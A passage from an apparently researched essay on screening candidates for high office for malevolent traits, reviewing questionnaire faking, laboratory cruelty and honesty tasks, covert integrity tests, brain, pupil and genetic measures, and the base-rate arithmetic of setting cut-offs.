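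McAuliffe's objection is therefore weaker, and Harris's reply stronger, if most malevolent candidates fake a lot rather than a little. Nobody has measured how much malevolent candidates for powerful posts fake. Dunlop and colleagues' review supports part of McAuliffe's case, because it finds that many methods of preventing faking have practical or psychometric drawbacks.

It is fair to call a questionnaire worse than useless if an employer treats a low score as a sign of good character. A high score is more informative, because hardly any applicant has a reason to pretend to be callous. An employer who uses a questionnaire should follow up high scores by checking references and records, and should check everyone else as carefully as if they had never taken it.

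## Testing behaviour: cruelty, exploitation and honesty

Because candidates can lie on a questionnaire without penalty, some researchers prefer to observe behaviour. They give people a chance to be cruel, greedy or dishonest, often with a small sacrifice or reward attached, and record what they choose. Candidates must not realise what the assessor is looking for, because most people can behave well for the duration of a short test.

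### Killing insects and blasting strangers

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether people who score high on sadism questionnaires act cruelly in the laboratory. They told psychology students that the study was about personality and tolerance for challenging jobs, then offered them a choice of four unpleasant tasks: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Students who chose killing received a modified coffee grinder and three cups, each holding a live pill bug and labelled with a name (Muffin, Ike or Tootsie). They had to drop the bugs into the grinder, force down the cover and grind them. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades and unharmed.

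Of the 71 students whose choices were recorded, about 27 per cent chose to kill pill bugs and another 27 per cent chose to help. Those who chose to kill had the highest average sadism scores. Each standard-deviation increase in sadism roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill when the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs were held constant. Low sensitivity to disgust does not explain this, because it was unrelated to sadism scores. However, the result is fragile, as it was no longer statistically significant without gender and fear of bugs in the analysis. A screening test that rejected everyone who chose to kill would also have excluded more than a quarter of these students.

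In the second study, another 71 students played a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. Before each of eight rounds, both players chose how loud a blast of noise the loser would hear, from 0 to 10. The opponent always chose 0, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. The researchers fixed the game so that every student won six rounds. Some students could blast the opponent immediately after a win. The others first had to count how often a given letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text, but they could skip both the counting and the blast.

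The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with aggression, with gender held constant.

| Trait | Strength of blasts when no work was needed | Number of times the student worked to blast |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | .57 | .40 |
| Psychopathy | .62 | .22 |
| Narcissism | .39 | −.04 |
| Machiavellianism | .12 | .04 |

Buckels and colleagues conclude that, among people with dark traits, only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person. This would help distinguish a leader who would only be rude to a defeated rival from one who would spend months ruining him. But when the researchers analysed all four traits together, the link between sadism and working to hurt someone was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .08). Judging by the reported statistics, this analysis also appears to have covered only about 27 of the 39 students in the work group. With so few people, the correlations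 of .40 for sadism and .22 for psychopathy are too close to show that sadists differ from psychopaths.

Psychopathy and everyday sadism may not be separate traits. Blötner, Spormann and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant*, describe earlier research in which short questionnaires for the two were almost perfectly correlated once measurement error was removed. In a more recent experiment, reported in PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, people high in psychopathy, especially those who were emotionally detached, were the most likely to enjoy cruelty.

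### How cruelty feels

Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, ran eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. In several, people chose how loudly and for how long to play harsh noise into someone's headphones. In another, they decided how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food had to eat. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, even after the researchers accounted for impulsivity and other dark traits. They were often as harsh to innocent people as to people who had insulted them.

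Sadistic participants also reported more pleasure during the aggression, but only if they believed the victim suffered. In one study, which Chester describes in an article for SPSP, the researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and told the rest that it had been only slightly annoying. Sadistic participants reported more enjoyment than others when told about the migraine, and less when told the noise was only annoying. Soon afterwards, they felt sadder and angrier than the others. Chester suggests that they might seek another victim to relieve this mood, as some drinkers treat a hangover with more alcohol. The studies did not test that idea, and *What is malevolence?* notes that nobody seems to have studied directly whether sadism is addictive.

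These samples are much larger than Buckels's, and they make it hard to dismiss answers to sadism questionnaires as boasting. But someone being screened could fake the pleasure ratings as easily as a questionnaire.

Choosing to view unpleasant pictures does not necessarily show a taste for suffering. In *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad*, Regehr, Williams and Buckels (2025) had people steer a stick figure towards a smiling face, which led to a pleasant picture, or a frowning one, which led to pictures such as injuries or suffering animals. In the second half of the task, the frowning face also earned points, and people high in sadism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism needed fewer points to choose it. When people could control how long they looked, those high in sadism spent less time on the pleasant pictures but did not linger on the unpleasant ones. They may have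 been avoiding other people's happiness more than seeking out pain.

### Games with money

Economists measure nastiness with games in which one player can destroy another's money. In a well-known version by Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), neither player gained from the destruction, yet when the rules hid who was responsible, players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions. Other versions charge the destroyer a fee, much as Buckels's students had to put in effort to harm someone. A high score does not necessarily indicate cruelty. In *The unfairness we feel*, participants watched another player win more for similar bets, then had a chance to destroy that player's coins. Those who took it may have resented the unfairness without having any general wish to hurt people.

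The trust game measures exploitation. The first player receives, say, £10 and can send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends everything, the second has £30 and can split it or keep it all. Karlan (2005) found that borrowers in a Peruvian microcredit programme who returned more in the game were more likely to repay their loans.

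Lying games often use dice. Suppose 60 applicants each roll a die in private and receive £10 if they report a six. About 10 should roll one. If 35 report a six, about 25 of them are probably lying, but the employer can't tell which 25. Asking for more rolls exposes only greedy liars. An applicant who claims ten sixes in a row is lying, but about 7 per cent of honest people would roll four or more sixes in ten attempts, so the employer can't distinguish them from a careful liar who claims four.

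Cheating in dice games predicts some dishonesty outside the laboratory. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) found that public transport passengers in France who travelled without a ticket were more likely to cheat in a dice game. Hanna and Wang (2017) found that government nurses in India who cheated in one were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. These are everyday offences with modest rewards, and the results concern differences between groups. The evidence for noise blasts and destruction games is weaker, because the studies above compare laboratory behaviour with questionnaire answers rather than with cruelty elsewhere.

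Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested how much such tasks reveal about dark traits. They gave 277 adults questionnaires, a lying game, gambling tasks, moral dilemmas and a strategy game. In the lying game, participants could earn more by misleading another player, who would then earn less. Narcissists lied slightly more often, but the model for narcissism predicted new people's scores no better than guessing the average. The model for psychopathy explained about half the variation in scores, but it used only age, gender and an empathy questionnaire, and none of the behavioural tasks. This comparison favours questionnaires, because the scores being predicted also came from a questionnaire. Even so, the results give employers little reason to expect that an hour of games will identify a psychopath.

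### One set of choices, many scores

A noise-blast task produces a list of loudness settings and durations, which a researcher must turn into a score. Suppose that over five rounds, one candidate, Anna, sets the loudness to 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, while another, Ben, sets it to 5 every time. Ben looks more aggressive if the score is the average setting (5 against 4) or the first setting, but Anna does if it is the loudest setting or the number of blasts above 8. A researcher who tries several scores and reports only the one that shows a link between personality and aggression can therefore report a link that doesn't exist.

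Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, counted at least 13 ways of scoring the competitive reaction time task (CRTT) in published research. They applied the published methods to data from three studies and got very different effect sizes and levels of significance. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) cites a review suggesting that researchers have used more than 150 scoring methods, but the paper's own analysis found that links with personality traits varied only slightly between methods. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends this flexibility, arguing that it lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses.

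That defence may be reasonable for research, but a screen needs one scoring rule, fixed in advance. In *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues propose a standard scoring method and provide free software for the task. A method like this would make candidates' scores comparable, though not necessarily accurate.

### Clear averages and poor rankings

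A task can clearly show how people in general behave and still be nearly useless for comparing two of them. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) demonstrated this with well-established tests of attention and impulse control. Almost everyone shows the effects these tests measure, but when the same people took them again about three weeks later, their scores on many of the tests had changed so much that the rankings were unreliable. The researchers called this the reliability paradox. Experimenters like tasks on which everyone reacts in much the same way because the average effect is easy to detect, but such tasks leave little real difference between people to measure.

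The same arithmetic applies to cruelty tasks, although Hedge and colleagues did not test them. Suppose 100 managers set the volume of a noise played to a victim, hear the victim cry out, and set it again. On average they turn it down by 5 points. Their true responses have a standard deviation of only 1 point, while chance and mood add error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

The average is very precise. A researcher could be 95 per cent confident that it lies between about 4.6 and 5.4, and nearly every manager turns the volume down. Individual scores are a different matter:

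- The reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, 1 / (1 + 4), or .20.
- Take a callous manager whose true response is 4 and a kind one whose true response is 6. The callous one will appear kinder about one time in four.
- If the company flags the 10 managers who turned the volume down least, it will catch only about 3 of the 10 who are truly least responsive. Picking names at random would catch 1.

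Averaging scores from 16 sessions would raise reliability to .80 if the errors were independent and nobody changed their behaviour. But most managers would have guessed what the test was for by the third or fourth session. Repeating the task might also change the people taking it. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review, describes a bug-grinding experiment in which people told to grind five bugs at the start had more favourable changes in mood than those told to grind one.

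### Tests that look like ordinary work

In a covert integrity test, police investigators stage an opportunity for misconduct that an officer cannot tell from ordinary work. For example, an actor hands in a wallet containing marked banknotes, or a call sends the officer to a flat where cash lies beside some drugs. Hidden cameras record what happens, and an officer who logs all the money passes. In the 2024 online discussion described earlier, Clare Diane Harris cited these tests as hard to manipulate, unlike laboratory games in which the respectable choice is obvious.

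New York's police department began testing officers on a large scale in the 1990s after a corruption scandal, and forces in Britain and Australia have also used the method. Random tests have generally caught few officers, while tests aimed at officers already under suspicion have caught more. This is consistent with most officers being honest, but word of a testing programme also spreads, and an officer who thinks any wallet might be a plant has a good reason to hand it in. That benefits the public, but it makes the tests less accurate because they miss officers who would steal if they felt safe.

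The tests are expensive for the information they provide. Each needs a plausible scene, actors, surveillance and legal advice, and usually yields one observation of one or two officers. Suppose a corrupt officer steals at 30 per cent of opportunities. He has a 70 per cent chance of passing one test and a 17 per cent chance of passing all five if he is tested five times. A failure is much more informative than a pass, unless it was only a procedural lapse, such as forgetting to fill in a form.

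The main objection to these tests is entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. English courts allow police to offer an ordinary opportunity to break the law but not to lure someone into doing so. A fair test would therefore use temptations that come with the job, at realistic values, without pressing the person being tested to give in. Few people know how they would respond to a bribe of ten years' salary, and most will never be offered one. Even a fair test deceives employees, and colleagues who suspect one another of being actors may work together less well.

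### Testing a leader

The FBI covertly tested members of the US Congress in the Abscam operation, which began in 1978. Agents posed as representatives of a wealthy Arab sheikh and offered the legislators bribes. Courts convicted one senator and six representatives. Another senator, Larry Pressler, refused the money. Several defendants claimed entrapment, but their convictions stood. The operation shows that investigators can test even senior politicians this way. It also let the executive branch choose which legislators to tempt, a power that a less scrupulous government could use to destroy its opponents.

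Bribery is unusually easy to test with a staged offer because accepting the bribe is the offence, whereas callousness has no equivalent test. An assessor could have an actor play a nervous assistant who loses an important document, then watch whether the candidate humiliates her. But decent people sometimes lose their temper, so one outburst is as unreliable a measure as one noise blast in a laboratory aggression test. Nobody can stage a convincing opportunity to order a massacre, and a minister in a war game knows that the casualties are imaginary.

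Visible tests are easier to arrange, but also easier to pass. A candidate for prime minister who is left alone with a noise machine and a helpless stranger will choose noise level 0. He also has reason to be polite to drivers and receptionists until he gets the job. After that, he may have less reason to behave well, because his staff depend on him and cruelty that would have ended his candidacy may now help him keep control. A test before appointment measures his behaviour while he needs other people's approval, so it can miss how dangerously he might behave once he no longer needs it.

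Testing a leader after appointment would solve that problem, but a head of government usually controls the services that would run the test, and can find out about it, cancel it or dismiss the people responsible. A company board is in a better position because it could make consent to occasional covert tests a condition of a chief executive's contract, without saying when or how they would take place. Consent would weaken the entrapment objection, and the chief executive could never be sure whether a frightened junior employee was reporting to the board. For this to work, the board would have to hire the testers itself and pay them from a budget that the chief executive cannot see or cut.

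## Measuring the brain and body

Measures of the brain and body appeal to people who want a manipulation-proof test because a candidate who suspects a test can choose to be polite but has little control over how wide his pupils open when he sees a picture of a wound. In the 2024 online discussion described earlier, Clare Diane Harris listed several methods worth investigating, but warned that many of the published effects are quite small and that no single method seemed useful on its own.

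### What the instruments record

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can record either the brain's anatomy or its activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp.

| Method | What it records | Typical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI | Size and shape of brain regions | Volume of a region in two groups of people |
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind brain activity by several seconds | Activity after mistakes and after correct responses |
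| EEG | Voltage at the scalp, to within thousandths of a second | Size of the wave that follows an event |
| Pupil measurement | Diameter of the pupil, many times a second | Widening at emotional and at neutral pictures |
| Startle measurement | Activity of the muscle that closes the eyelid after a sudden noise | Strength of the blink during unpleasant and neutral pictures |

People can't change the shape of their brain shortly before a test, and a startle blink is a reflex. Many EEG waves appear within half a second of an event, which leaves little time to plan a response. Of these measures, functional MRI depends most on cooperation, because the person has to lie still for a long time and do the task as instructed.

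### One session, from picture to score

The shortest of these tests takes a few minutes. *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy* (Burley, Gray and Snowden, 2018) tested 82 male offenders in British secure psychiatric hospitals. Each man sat in a dark, quiet room in front of a laptop with an eye tracker, and only had to watch the screen and keep his head still. For each picture, he saw a grey screen with a cross for two seconds, the picture for two seconds, and then a plain grey screen for five. Ten of the 30 pictures were unpleasant, ten were pleasant and ten were neutral. All were greyscale and matched for brightness and contrast, because pupils react to light as well as emotion.

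To turn the recording into a score, the researchers removed implausible jumps in the data, averaged the two eyes, and subtracted the pupil's size just before each picture appeared. They then subtracted the average response to neutral pictures from the average response to emotional ones. If a man's pupils widened by 0.05 mm at neutral pictures and 0.15 mm at unpleasant ones, his score for unpleasant pictures would be 0.10 mm. A score near zero would mean that unpleasant pictures, such as wounds and weapons, widened his pupils about as much as neutral ones, such as furniture.

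Burley and colleagues expected low scores from men who rated high on Factor 1 of the PCL-R, which covers charm, manipulation and callousness. Factor 1 ratings correlated with scores at −.23, but only from one to two seconds after each picture appeared. Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial conduct, made no difference. This is encouraging for efforts to detect callous people who have good self-control.

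However, the effect is too small to be useful for screening. If the correlation is right and both measures are normally distributed, flagging the tenth of people with the weakest pupil response would catch about 18 per cent of the most callous tenth, compared with 10 per cent from picking the same number at random.

The other results were inconsistent. Men with high Factor 1 scores also responded less to angry faces, but not less to frightened faces or unpleasant sounds. Their pupils widened more than other men's at happy faces, which the researchers had not expected. An earlier study of undergraduates had found no link between psychopathy and pupil response. The researchers tested many kinds of stimulus and time windows, so some of the positive results could be due to chance. The sample was also unusual because 61 per cent of the men were taking antipsychotic drugs, although the researchers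 found a similar pattern after allowing for medication.

### Startle and brain waves

Most people blink harder at a sudden noise while looking at something unpleasant. In 1993, Patrick, Bradley and Lang tested this in 54 imprisoned sex offenders. According to Burley and colleagues, unpleasant pictures strengthened the blink in men with low psychopathy scores but not in men with high ones, and the difference was again related only to Factor 1. The study inspired much later research, but it compared the averages of small groups, so it provides only a rough estimate of the effect's size and no tested cut-off for classifying individuals.

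Effect sizes for EEG are also small. Gao and Raine (2009) pooled 38 studies of the P3, a wave that appears about a third of a second after something noteworthy. On average, antisocial people had smaller waves by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen antisocial person would have a smaller wave than a randomly chosen comparison person 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

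Two other brain waves follow a mistake. The first, the error-related negativity, is largely automatic, and the second, the error positivity, reflects more conscious awareness of the error. *Neurocognitive predictors of treatment completion and daytime activities at follow-up* describes two studies in which offenders had a normal first wave and a weak second one. A third study, of young adults with multiple problems, found the reverse. Both results could be true because the groups differed in age and background, but an assessor wouldn't know which wave to look at in a 55-year-old minister.

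### Predicting rearrest from a scan

*Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to predict conduct from brain activity. The researchers scanned 96 men, aged 20 to 52, before their release from two state prisons in New Mexico. In the scanner, the men did a go/no-go task, which tests how well people can hold back a habitual response. They had to press a button as quickly as possible when they saw an X and do nothing when they saw a K. Because 84 per cent of the letters were X's, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the K's.

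The researchers focused on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people notice mistakes and adjust their behaviour. To choose the spot without looking at the prisoners' results, they used scans of 102 non-offenders doing the same task. They drew a sphere with a radius of 14 mm around the point that reacted most strongly to errors in those scans. Each prisoner's score was his average activity in that sphere after wrong presses compared with correct ones.

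A background-check company then searched for new arrests over a follow-up period of up to four years, with an average of almost three. Police rearrested about 53 per cent of the men. The rearrest rate was 60 per cent among men with below-median activity and 46 per cent among those with above-median activity.

After the researchers adjusted for age, PCL-R factor scores, drug and alcohol problems, and mistakes on the task, each one-unit increase in activity was associated with a rate of rearrest roughly 50 per cent lower, compared with 28 per cent lower before the adjustment. Neither the mistakes nor activity in a comparison region predicted rearrest, so the scan seemed to provide information about the risk of rearrest that performance on the task did not.

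Only nine men were rearrested for a violent offence, too few to analyse separately, so the study shows almost nothing about violence. The scan would also have been a poor screen. If a parole board had flagged the half with low activity, it would have caught about 29 of the 51 men who were later rearrested and cleared about 26 of the 45 who were not, a sensitivity of 57 per cent and a specificity of 58 per cent. Aharoni and colleagues doubted that brain markers could ever outperform existing risk assessments on their own, though they thought a combination might. They also thought courts would accept such evidence more readily for treatment decisions than for sentencing.

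### From one sample to the next person

All these figures come from the same men whose data the researchers used to build their model. This makes the model's predictions look better than they are, because a model fitted to any group picks up chance patterns in that group along with the real one. Suppose a researcher tries 20 meaningless brain measures on 30 people. On average, one of the 20 will correlate with their behaviour at .36 or more, in either direction, by chance. In the next 30 people, that measure's expected correlation is zero. Aharoni's team avoided the worst of this by choosing the brain region in advance, but they still used the same 96 men to estimate how much weight to give the scan and to judge how well it worked.

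The team published its data, which allowed the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack to check the result. In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* (2013), he first reproduced the association. He and the statistician Jeanette Mumford then cross-validated the model. They fitted it to nine-tenths of the men, predicted the outcomes of the remaining tenth, and rotated the groups until every man had been left out. They did this 100 times with different random divisions.

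They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where 0 is perfect. A model that gave every man the same prediction scored 0.214. Adding brain activity improved the score to 0.207, and adding age as well brought it to 0.203. Poldrack called the scan's benefit "exceedingly small" and pointed out that cheaper measures might do as well. The original team later reported an AUC of .76 for non-violent crimes six months after release, but Poldrack told a reader that this still did not test prediction outside the sample.

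Cross-validation is also a fairly weak test, since all the men came from the same prisons and were scanned on the same scanner. Some of the original researchers ran a harder test by trying the task on women. In *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*, Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) scanned 248 women before release and followed them for almost seven years on average. Women with high activity at the same spot were more likely to be rearrested for non-violent offences, the opposite of the result in men. Adding the scan to age and PCL-R scores raised the AUC from .683 to .701, which means that out of 1,000 pairs of one woman who was rearrested and one who was not, about 18 more would be ranked in the right order.

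Allen and colleagues treat this as a partial replication and suggest that anxiety or borderline personality traits might explain the reversal, though their analyses gave little support to anxiety and only partial support to borderline traits. For a screen, a reversal is worse than no effect, because an employer who applied the rule from the men's study to women would flag the safer ones. Allen and colleagues also cite a study of young men that failed to find the effect. In a dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, Allen (2021) tested the model on the women and another 290 men and found "modest support" for it. In the men, the support concerned violent felonies, which had been too rare to analyse in 2013.

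Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*, used functional MRI and EEG data together to train a classifier, a machine-learning program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups. They reported that it predicted rearrest. But all 45 men came from the original 96, so the result is not independent confirmation, and a classifier that combines several measures can easily fit chance patterns in such a small group.

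### Reviews of the psychopathic brain

Many other studies compare psychopathic prisoners with other people without trying to predict anything. *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* (Saladino, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which violent offenders with psychopathy had less grey matter than non-offenders in the front of the brain and at the tips of the temporal lobes. The review concludes that weak empathy and guilt in such offenders are strongly associated with smaller or less developed brain regions.

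Jalava and colleagues (2021) give good reason to distrust summaries like this. They collected the structural MRI studies of psychopathy that used the PCL-R and compared the results with what review articles said about them. Roughly two-thirds of the results in the original studies were null, meaning no reliable difference was found, compared with about a tenth of the results the reviews cited. A judge or company director who reads only reviews would therefore think the evidence far more consistent than it is. This bias can arise without dishonesty, because one scan can yield dozens of comparisons and a reviewer with limited space will tend to mention those that showed a difference.

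Deming and Koenigs (2020) pooled functional MRI studies and found that psychopathy was associated with more activity during tasks in an area that included the amygdala, a small structure involved in responding to threats, and with less in part of the anterior cingulate. This conflicts with many researchers' view that psychopathic people have an underactive amygdala, although the tasks differed widely between studies and that view may still hold for some of them. A test built on it ten years ago might have scored people in the wrong direction. The finding also matters for pupil tests, because Burley and colleagues justify theirs partly by saying that the pupil reflects amygdala activity.

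### Repeatability and sample size

A more basic problem with functional MRI is that people who do the same task in the scanner twice often get different results. Elliott and colleagues (2020) found an average reliability of .40 across 90 experiments with about 1,000 people. In two newer datasets covering a range of common tasks, reliability ranged from .07 to .49. At .40, someone whose first scan puts them at the 90th percentile should expect to land at about the 70th on the second.

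The likely cause is the reliability paradox described in the previous section, because researchers chose these tasks for the response they produce in nearly everyone's brain. Aharoni's team acknowledged the need to show that scores are repeatable. They drew thousands of random samples from the same 96 men to check whether a few unusual men had produced the result, but this method can't show whether any of the men would get the same score a month later.

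Marek and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly brains and behaviour are linked in three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. The typical correlation between a brain measure and a trait such as cognitive ability was about .01, and the cutoff for the strongest 1 per cent of correlations was mostly only around .06. They concluded that reliable findings usually need thousands of people, but a typical study has a few dozen. Detecting a correlation of .10 with reasonable confidence takes nearly 800 people.

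Defenders of smaller studies reply that Marek's team looked mainly at brain anatomy and at scans of people at rest, and that giving a well-chosen task to people with extreme traits could reveal larger effects. They may be right. A developer of a malevolence test could find out by scanning a few hundred people, fixing the scoring rule, and then testing that rule on a few hundred new people who resemble the candidates.

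### Genetic scores

Genetic measures seem impossible to manipulate, since people can't alter the DNA they were born with. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about half the variation in antisocial behaviour. A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited tendency toward a trait.

These scores predict very little about an individual adult. Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) pooled genetic data on about 85,000 people and produced scores that were associated with conduct disorder and criminal convictions in other samples. But such scores usually explain at most a few per cent of the differences between people. If an employer used a score that explained 2 per cent and flagged the highest-scoring tenth, it would catch about 15 per cent of the most antisocial tenth, on the same assumptions as the pupil example. The genetic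 influences they found also overlapped heavily with those on depression, so the employer might reject people prone to depression instead.

A genetic score is fixed at conception and doesn't reflect anything the person has done since. Identical twins get the same score even if only one of them has become a torturer. By the time someone is a candidate for high office, there are decades of conduct to examine, and that conduct is better evidence than the tendency that may have contributed to it. Harris considered genetic scores in adults and structural scans used alone to be non-starters.

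### Learning from people who were caught

Even with perfectly repeatable scanners and thousands of participants, researchers would still need to label which brain scans come from dangerous people in order to train a classifier. So far, nearly all their examples of dangerous people come from prisons and secure hospitals. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* notes that research on brain markers of crime has generally focused on antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy because these conditions are the most closely linked to reoffending.

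Prisoners differ from executives in many ways besides callousness. In Aharoni's sample, 87 per cent of the men assessed had been dependent on at least one drug and 58 per cent on alcohol. A classifier trained to separate such men from healthy volunteers could do well by detecting the effects of drug use, medication, poor schooling or years in prison. It would then miss a ruthless chief executive with none of these and might flag a kind one who had recovered from addiction.

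Rearrest is also a problematic outcome to predict, because it requires someone to commit an offence and get caught, and people with poor self-control are worse at avoiding getting caught. Aharoni's task measures how the brain reacts when a person fails to hold back a response. The callous people Althaus and Baumann fear most plan carefully and learn quickly from mistakes, so they would probably produce reassuring results.

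Yang, Raine and colleagues (2005) recruited people from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and compared psychopathic people who had criminal convictions with others who had avoided conviction. The 16 with high psychopathy scores and convictions had 22 per cent less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex than the comparison group. The 13 with high scores and no convictions showed no reliable reduction. The groups were small, so the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that a classifier trained on convicted psychopathic people could miss those without convictions. Even those without convictions were temporary workers, so the finding may not apply to political leaders.

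Researchers could collect better examples by scanning managers and seeing which ones an independent inquiry later finds guilty of bullying or fraud. This would take many years and thousands of volunteers, and the most skilful manipulators would still be labelled harmless.

### Control and intention

People have some control over these measures. Anyone can ruin a scan by moving or by not doing the task properly. Technicians will often notice and can repeat the scan, but they can't get a usable result from someone who won't cooperate. A board would have to decide in advance how to treat a candidate whose scans keep failing, since some people's scans fail because of anxiety or claustrophobia.

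People can also change the response itself. Saladino and colleagues cite research in which people raised or lowered their empathic response by choosing whose perspective to take. In an experiment by Meffert and colleagues (2013), psychopathic offenders who simply watched films of hands touching or hurting each other showed weaker brain responses than other men. When the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. An ambitious candidate has more reason to make that effort during a test than later, when deciding whom to dismiss.

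Even an honest and accurate measurement would not reveal an intention to harm anyone. A surgeon might react weakly to pictures of wounds because she sees wounds every day, and a candidate on medication might react weakly to everything. Someone with a muted response to suffering may still believe that cruelty is wrong and act accordingly. A strong response doesn't guarantee kindness either. Saladino and colleagues describe studies in which people's brains responded less to the pain of those they considered immoral or outsiders. A leader could therefore react normally to every picture in the test and still feel very little for the people he regards as enemies.

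## Setting a cut-off when dangerous people are rare

Whatever the method, someone has to decide how bad a result must be before it disqualifies a candidate. Intuition is a poor guide here because, when few candidates have the trait, most people who fail even a good test don't have it.

### What a flag means

Suppose a government screens 1,000 officials and 2 per cent of them are malevolent, a rate within the range of estimates discussed earlier. The test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent.

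| | Malevolent | Not malevolent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Cleared | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged officials are malevolent, a positive predictive value of 14 per cent.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any base rate. Call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*. The chance that a randomly chosen official is both malevolent and flagged is *bs*. The chance that an official is flagged but not malevolent is (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). The positive predictive value is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

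*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) = 0.14

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the test, the odds that an official is malevolent are 1 to 49. The test flags 80 per cent of malevolent officials and 10 per cent of the others, so a flag is eight times as likely if the official is malevolent (a likelihood ratio of eight). Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 49, which is again a probability of 14 per cent.

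Psychologists learned this largely from Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. A minister makes the same mistake if he hears that the test catches 80 per cent of malevolent people and concludes that a flagged official is 80 per cent likely to be malevolent.

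Meehl and Rosen also proposed that a test should produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. The test in the example fails this benchmark. A government that cleared all 1,000 officials without testing would be right 980 times, but one that relied on the test would be right 898 times. However, the benchmark treats wrongly flagging an official and clearing a malevolent one as equally bad, and most people would not accept that for a powerful post.

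The example also assumes a test that is more accurate than is typical. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) measures a test's accuracy by *d′*, the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. It reports that commonly used diagnostic tests typically have a *d′* between 1 and 2, and that values of 3 or more are rare. An aptitude test that the US armed forces used to predict job success in the Navy had a *d′* of only 0.6 to 0.8. If scores are normally distributed, the test in the example has a *d′* of about 2.1. With a *d′* of 0.7 and the same specificity, it would catch only about 6 of the 20 malevolent officials and still wrongly flag 98 others.

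### Adding a second test

The government could give the 114 flagged officials a second test and exclude only those who fail both. Suppose the first test is an interview, the second is a set of ratings by colleagues, and the two are equally accurate with independent errors. The second test flags about 13 of the 16 malevolent officials and 10 of the 98 others, which raises the positive predictive value to 57 per cent. But about 7 of the 20 malevolent officials (36 per cent) would now avoid exclusion.

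Raising the cut-off on the first test until it wrongly flagged only 10 people would be cheaper, but it would catch only 8 of the 20 dangerous people. The table compares these options and shows the results when the two tests make some of the same errors.

| Rule | Malevolent officials flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| One test with a higher cut-off | 8 | 10 | 46% |
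| Fail both tests, independent errors | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Fail both tests, shared errors | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Fail either test, independent errors | 19 | 186 | 9% |
| Fail either test, shared errors | 18 | 147 | 11% |

Charm is one cause of shared errors. A malevolent official who charms the interviewer has probably charmed his colleagues too, so asking them adds little to the chance of catching him. Similarly, a shy or blunt official may make a poor impression on everyone. In the rows with shared errors, each test on its own is as accurate as before, but half of the ordinary officials who fail the interview also get bad ratings from colleagues. An official who fails both tests then has a 22 per cent chance of being malevolent, instead of 57 per cent. Slightly more of the 20 malevolent officials fail both tests, 14 instead of 13, but 2 pass both, compared with about 1 if the errors were independent.

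An assessor who misses the overlap will be far too confident. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact. Here, an assessor who multiplied the two likelihood ratios (8 × 8) would report a probability of 57 per cent when the true probability was 22 per cent.

Assessors can reduce the overlap by working separately and by choosing methods with different weaknesses. If the interviewer reads the colleagues' ratings before the interview, the interviewer's judgment will partly repeat theirs. A record of bullying complaints that independent investigators upheld complements an interview better, because charming the interviewer does not change what the investigators found.

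### Ten spies among 10,000

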